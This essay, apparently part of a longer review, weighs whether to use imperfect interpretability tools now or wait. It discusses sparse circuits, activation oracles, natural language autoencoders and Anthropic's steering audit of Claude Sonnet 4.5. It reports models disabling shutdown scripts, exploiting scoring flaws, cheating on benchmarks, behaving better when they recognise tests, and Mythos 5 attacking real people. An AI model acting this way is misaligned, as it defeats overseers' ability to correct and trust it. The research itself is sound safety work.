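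One circuit uses 12 nodes and nine connections to determine whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Another measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Because a long list dilutes this average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than a low loss, because the researchers had not used such long lists to find the circuit. In a later study of these models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain many single weights, far more than in ordinary models.

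The disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, so they have begun training "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. In early tests, changing a part of the sparse model and translating the change had the expected effect on the ordinary model. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, as they point out, so reconstruction error returns.

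Even without a bridge, searching for a circuit can produce artifacts. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then tried the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

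Drori also used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the prompts used to find the circuits, the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model must have used something like the first rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the circuits were nearly always wrong on those prompts, as they would be if they used the second rule.

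Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The search also set removed activations to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know. Oracles did well at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained models to keep, but some of their answers are made up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticises a common training set because the activations may not contain the answers to many of its questions, so training can reward guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were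 too generic to check.

The original paper, *Activation Oracles*, includes an informal test in which a model described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text without needing to be asked questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the error ‖h − R(V(h))‖². This objective doesn't require the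 text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, no better than many sparse dictionaries. But they were more useful for auditing a model, from Samuel Marks and colleagues' auditing game, that secretly exploited flaws in how its answers were scored. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the data.

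Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the rabbit couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's text suggested a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text, turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, most often giving lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". The result is further evidence that Claude models plan at the line break. The tool is not a sparse dictionary, though it comes from the same company.

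The main danger is that the verbalizer is a language model and can make its own inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could "describe structure that is not actually present" in the activation. They found that its explanations contained many false claims about the text Claude had read. For example, one explanation named a particular Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what Claude was thinking.

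The audit has a similar problem. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the scoring flaws from a fictional study. A correct explanation could therefore come partly from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activation. This hardly matters for finding a hypothesis, but it matters for a claim about what the activation contains.

More training does not seem to solve the problem. The rate of false claims in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training made explanations more useful but also added more unsupported details. These details increased more slowly with a different objective, based on the whole range of activations that fit a text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in other ways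 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, but found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

The problem may come from the reconstruction objective. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether explanations could be used to pick out a true account of an activation. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It won only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. Reconstruction rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, and a false detail may do that as well as a true one.

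### The regress argument

Each of these methods removes some defects of sparse dictionaries and introduces others. The regress argument against waiting is that if any unexplained error or artifact disqualifies a tool, the same rule will disqualify its replacement, and probably every tool after that.

Better methods would not remove the problem. The only complete description of a model is the full list of its weights, which developers already have and cannot understand. Any description short enough to understand leaves something out. Researchers need other tools to check whether the omitted part matters, and those tools have defects too.

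Bushnaq and colleagues accept a version of this point for their own method. Unused parts of a network interfere with one another slightly, and a thorough enough search could combine these small effects into a large change in the output. Researchers who demanded complete robustness might therefore reject a decomposition that is right in every way they care about.

The regress argument refutes only the view that researchers should wait for perfect tools. Every tool misses something, but current interpretability tools might miss too much to support many of the claims people make with them.

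### A threshold stated in advance

The objector's best reply is that a tool doesn't have to be perfect. Researchers can state in advance how much error they will accept and wait for a tool that meets that threshold. This stops the regress, and laboratories set such criteria for their own methods. But nobody seems to have stated a threshold for claims about a model's mechanisms in general.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness their method needs. They suggest considering which pieces a researcher will realistically want to remove, and on which inputs. This standard is sensible for one use, but it doesn't establish a general point at which researchers should stop waiting for better tools.

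The target loss of 0.15 in the work on sparse models was at least fixed beforehand, but Drori's results show that meeting it is not enough. Drori ran the search for the pronoun circuit 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15, but many of those failed when both names had the same gender. A threshold for reconstruction error would have a similar weakness for rare features.

A more useful threshold would apply to a specific claim, such as that a circuit is the whole mechanism for some behaviour. Researchers could require the circuit to give the same answer as the full model on 90% of prompts of a new kind. They could also require the same search to find no circuit of similar size for a nonsense task. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, suggested also testing the circuit by removing random or deliberately damaging subsets of the parts of the model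 outside it, instead of always removing all of them. The 90% is arbitrary, but people could argue about it before they saw the results.

Some existing findings, such as the one on latents for singular and plural subjects, would already meet a threshold of this kind for a weaker claim. An objector who adopts thresholds can therefore ask researchers to delay some claims, but no longer has a reason to ask them to delay all claims.

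### Developing tools without using them

The strong conclusion also assumes that researchers could develop better tools just as well without applying the current ones. The early history of parameter decomposition partly supports this assumption. Researchers worked mainly on toy networks with known mechanisms, where they could see that the first version worked only with exactly the right settings. They fixed this without studying any real model's behaviour. But success on toy networks could not show whether the method would work on language models.

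NLAs depended much more on earlier tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLAs' explanations with SAEs, attribution graphs and steering. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team trained the NLA for the audit at a layer where earlier researchers had found a dictionary latent for flaws in how answers were scored. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the scoring flaws that explained them. Without the earlier result, the team might have chosen the wrong layer and concluded that NLAs were no help.

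Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of research as a cycle. Researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. If it fails, they need a better proposal or a better way of dividing the network. Researchers who stopped using the current tools would lose many of the tests that show whether the proposal or the division is at fault. This is a reason to keep using the tools, but researchers can do so while treating the results as provisional.

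## The cost of waiting

Premise 5 is that we can wait for better tools without losing much. Developers keep releasing models whether or not anyone understands them, and they decide on each release using the evidence they have at the time. Waiting does harm if today's tools can improve those decisions, even slightly, and helps if the tools would make them worse.

### The argument from short timelines

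In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, was plausibly near. It wanted to work on problems that someone has to solve before AGI arrives, and to measure progress with "proxy tasks". These are tasks that researchers can score on today's models, and success on them should be good evidence of progress on the real problem.

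The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model, reading its chain of thought, steering it or training a probe. Researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks, but should then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful.

In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown came first. When researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine a single activation. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same change, so the explanation may not apply to them.)

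Amodei felt a similar urgency because of two forecasts he made in April 2025. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, the tools would arrive three to nine years after the AI they were needed for. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability.

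Amodei mainly recommends building better tools faster, which someone who wants to stop applying the present ones could also accept. But Amodei thinks the tools can be useful before they are finished, and expects each advance to make a model's problems somewhat easier to diagnose. The disagreement with premise 5 is therefore about whether partial tools already help with real decisions.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

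Nanda's main example of a partial tool that helped is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. According to Nanda, the model's measured misalignment had fallen to 0% because it had become far better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the difference in activations between two prompts, the model stopped recognising the tests and its measured misalignment rose to about 8%.

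Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model broadly supports this story, but not all of it. The 0% comes from 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model a chance to act unethically in its own interest, such as by deleting evidence. In over 80% of its answers, Claude remarked that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned actions.

The researchers then steered Claude away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were latents from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between paired prompts, such as a description of a fictional scenario and a description of a real one. Every direction made Claude mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. The highest rate was 8–9%, and most directions gave 0–5%. Subtracting ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance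 alone was probably not enough to cause them.

The 8% is therefore the largest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make any effects visible. It is good evidence that test recognition can affect Claude's behaviour, but it is not an estimate of how often Claude would misbehave in ordinary use. Results on two other sets of prompts were also weaker:

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 misaligned |
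|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | No figure |

With test recognition suppressed, the newer model's rates of research sabotage stayed far below Claude Sonnet 4's. They should have risen to the older model's level if test recognition explained the whole improvement. Anthropic concluded that the newer model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and partly on real improvement.

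The paired prompts did not mention good or bad conduct, but the researchers could not fully rule out that the directions also contained something related to ethical behaviour. Steering may also have made Claude reason less carefully. To check whether the latents mattered without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the latents' activity predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. As with Gemma's entity latents, the evidence that steering changes behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that the same latents control it in normal use.

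Nanda says that the successful method was simple, and that the field's long effort at reverse engineering was basically useless here. This understates the dictionary's usefulness a little. Researchers had used it to compare versions of Claude from different stages of training, and found that four latents related to fiction, suspicion and AI safety had become more active on the tests. One of them, "fake or suspicious content", was among the directions that most clearly increased concerning behaviour in longer simulated conversations. But the difference between the "fictional" and "real" prompts also had a clear effect and took far less work to obtain.

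If Anthropic had waited for better tools instead of using steering, it would have had a perfect score from a model whose outputs kept mentioning tests, and little idea of how much the score depended on the model treating the situation as a possible test. The researchers still do not understand the mechanism, but they learned enough to treat the score with caution before the release.

### Models that recognise tests

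The problem that steering partly solved for Sonnet 4.5 has since become more common. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that it mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When AISI asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models, so it may only have become more willing to mention its suspicions.

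In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a rate of growth. But the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

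It is less clear how much these suspicions change what models do. Two experiments from November 2026 seem to disagree:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.
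- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' handling of safety-related obstacles in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made it do much better, and giving it a false purpose made it do much worse.

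The results may be compatible, because peralice's line also included a hint about what the benchmark measured. If the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the fact that it is a test, steering against "this is a test" could leave much of the problem in place. The OpenAI results also show that a test can make a model look worse than it is in real use, so suspicion doesn't always improve a score.

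Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

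This matters for premise 5 because people who refuse to use interpretability tools still have to judge models, and they will mostly rely on behaviour. The more often models recognise tests, the weaker the evidence from a good score, and the more that even rough interpretability evidence could add. Researchers can also respond without interpretability tools, by making tests more realistic or by comparing them with real use as Hsu and Arnesen did.

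### A worked example

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a finding has a probability p of being right. Acting on it gains G if it is right and costs C if it is wrong, while doing nothing is worth zero. The expected value of acting now is

pG − (1 − p)C

Suppose that after t years a better tool would raise the probability to q, but that each year carries a chance h that the answer comes too late to matter. The expected value of waiting is

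(1 − h)ᵗ × (qG − (1 − q)C)

Let p be 0.7, q be 0.95, h be 30%, and G and C both be 10. Acting now is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Acting after the wait would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, but the answer has only a 49% chance of still mattering after two years and a 34% chance after three. Waiting is therefore worth 4.4 if it takes two years and 3.1 if it takes three. The table also shows the results when mistakes do more harm.

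| | Error costs 10 | Error costs 20 | Error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 1 | −23 |
| Wait two years | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Wait three years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the choice depends on whether the better tool takes two years or three, which nobody can predict. If the harm is twice the benefit, waiting is better even if the tool takes three years. If the harm is ten times the benefit, acting now is worse than doing nothing. In general, acting is better than doing nothing only if p is greater than C/(G + C), which is 50%, 67% and 91% in the three columns.

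The case for waiting also depends on how much better the new tool is. With the original costs, waiting two years is worth more than acting now only if the new tool raises the probability above about 91%. If it raises the probability only to 85%, waiting is worth 3.4. There is some reason to expect modest improvements, since newer sparse dictionaries often reconstructed activations better without becoming more useful.

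A third choice, between acting at once and waiting for years, is to run more experiments with existing tools. Suppose a month of these would raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.85. After allowing for the small chance that the answer comes too late, this is worth about 6.8, more than either acting now or waiting. Research on the refusal direction is a real example, because researchers could have corrected several mistakes early on by choosing different prompts.

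### How much time is left

The 30% annual chance of being too late is the least certain number in the example, and informed people disagree widely about the underlying forecasts. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take much longer, now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

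For simplicity, this comparison treats a finding as too late once the predicted event has happened. On Legg's figure, waiting until the end of 2027 would be worth about 3.2, less than acting now. If "a couple of years" in Patel's forecast means an even chance within two years, a two-year wait would be worth 4.5, slightly more than acting now. On Erdil's 20%, it would be worth 7.2. With everything else unchanged, the choice between acting on a finding now and waiting could therefore depend on which forecast is used.

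The three forecasts are about different events, and none of them marks exactly when a finding stops being useful. A finding about a particular model may lose most of its value much sooner, when the developer replaces that model. A general discovery about how networks represent information could still be useful after AGI arrives. The relevant deadline is the date of the decision the finding is meant to inform. For an audit, that may be a few weeks away even if AGI is decades away.

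### Uses that people can reverse

People can often act on a finding in a limited way and change course later, although the worked example treats acting as a single commitment. Suppose a developer uses a doubtful latent only to choose which conversations a person should review. This gains 3 if the finding is right and loses 1 in wasted effort if it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. If the developer can still make the larger decision in two years with a better tool, the total is 1.8 + 4.4 = 6.2, which is more than either acting fully now or only waiting. This assumes that the limited use does not delay the better tool.

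A limited use of a finding can be worthwhile even if the finding is probably wrong. With these gains and losses, the use breaks even when the finding has a 25% chance of being right. Stating the context of use in advance, as drug developers do, helps keep the use limited.

Anthropic took the steering results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reason to make its tests more realistic. If the researchers had been wrong about the steering directions, the company would have spent effort on better tests that it probably needed anyway. It would have been much riskier to treat the steered score as the model's true rate of misalignment and base the release decision on that number alone.

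### False reassurance

The table's last column matters most when a tool makes people feel safer than they should. If an audit wrongly concludes that a model has no dangerous goal, a developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. A poor tool can then be worse than no tool, and waiting to make the claim is the right choice. Current tools also provide their weakest evidence for claims that something is absent, as this one does.

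The audit of Sonnet 4.5 has a mild version of this problem. Anthropic took the low rates under steering as a positive sign that Claude was "genuinely fairly aligned", but that inference depends on how completely the steering removed Claude's recognition of tests. Researchers could count how often Claude mentioned a test, but not how often it recognised one without saying so. On the financial crimes prompts, Claude seldom mentioned a test even before steering, so the unchanged 0% could reflect either good behaviour or recognition that the steering did not remove. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

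Researchers could measure this risk using models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. For a similar project, Tim Hua and collaborators trained models to act differently when tested. If steering such a model fails to bring out the behaviour it shows outside tests, a reassuring result from the same method is less trustworthy.

Incomplete reporting can also mislead people. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored how much the model's recognition of tests had affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the score reached the relevant threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. It adds that Anthropic published little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without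 that information, readers cannot tell how far to correct the model's safety scores. Anthropic did describe the behavioural effects as modest so far for Claude Sonnet 5.

But avoiding interpretability tools does not prevent false reassurance. The most misleading number in the Sonnet 4.5 case was the original 0%, which came from an ordinary behavioural test, and steering made people trust it less. The danger is relying on a single favourable result from any kind of tool. Amodei wants companies to use interpretability in their safety tests, but he thinks it is too early for governments to mandate it because nobody yet knows what a law should require.

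### Basic science and research by AI

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects to the reasoning behind the pragmatic approach. He thinks people who choose projects by expected impact tend to miss important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Ngo suspects they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that seemed likely to work within ten years.

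People made two main replies to Ngo. One was that most progress comes from modest improvements, so a field that ignores them will probably achieve less. The other was that curiosity also drove the development of AI and so helped create the present danger. Ngo answered that AI advanced so quickly because researchers gave up trying to understand intelligence and pursued measurable results instead, but admitted that explanations like this are easy to find in hindsight.

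The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection. Its members agree that some people should do curiosity-driven research, but disagree about how much the field needs. They think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, though they find it hard to judge how crowded the more ambitious work is.

Ngo's argument is not much of a reason to wait, because a curious scientist would also want to use the available instruments. But it does expose a weakness in the worked example, which treats a finding as valuable only if someone already has a use for it. A researcher who relied on such calculations would never study a puzzle with no obvious application. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, steering changed the score but the mechanism behind the change remained unknown, and such a researcher might never look for it.

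A better reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do much of the research. If they could produce the better tool in one year instead of two or three, waiting would be worth 6.3 in the worked example, compared with 4 for acting now. People might then regret spending years on tools that an AI system could replace in a few weeks.

However, the same progress would probably bring the deadline closer. If AI that can do interpretability research also raises the annual chance of being too late from 30% to 60%, a one-year wait is worth only 3.6. Someone would also have to validate the new tools, with special care if the AI system that designed them might be misaligned. They could test such a system's methods on planted behaviours, like those in AuditBench, as long as the system did not choose the cases.
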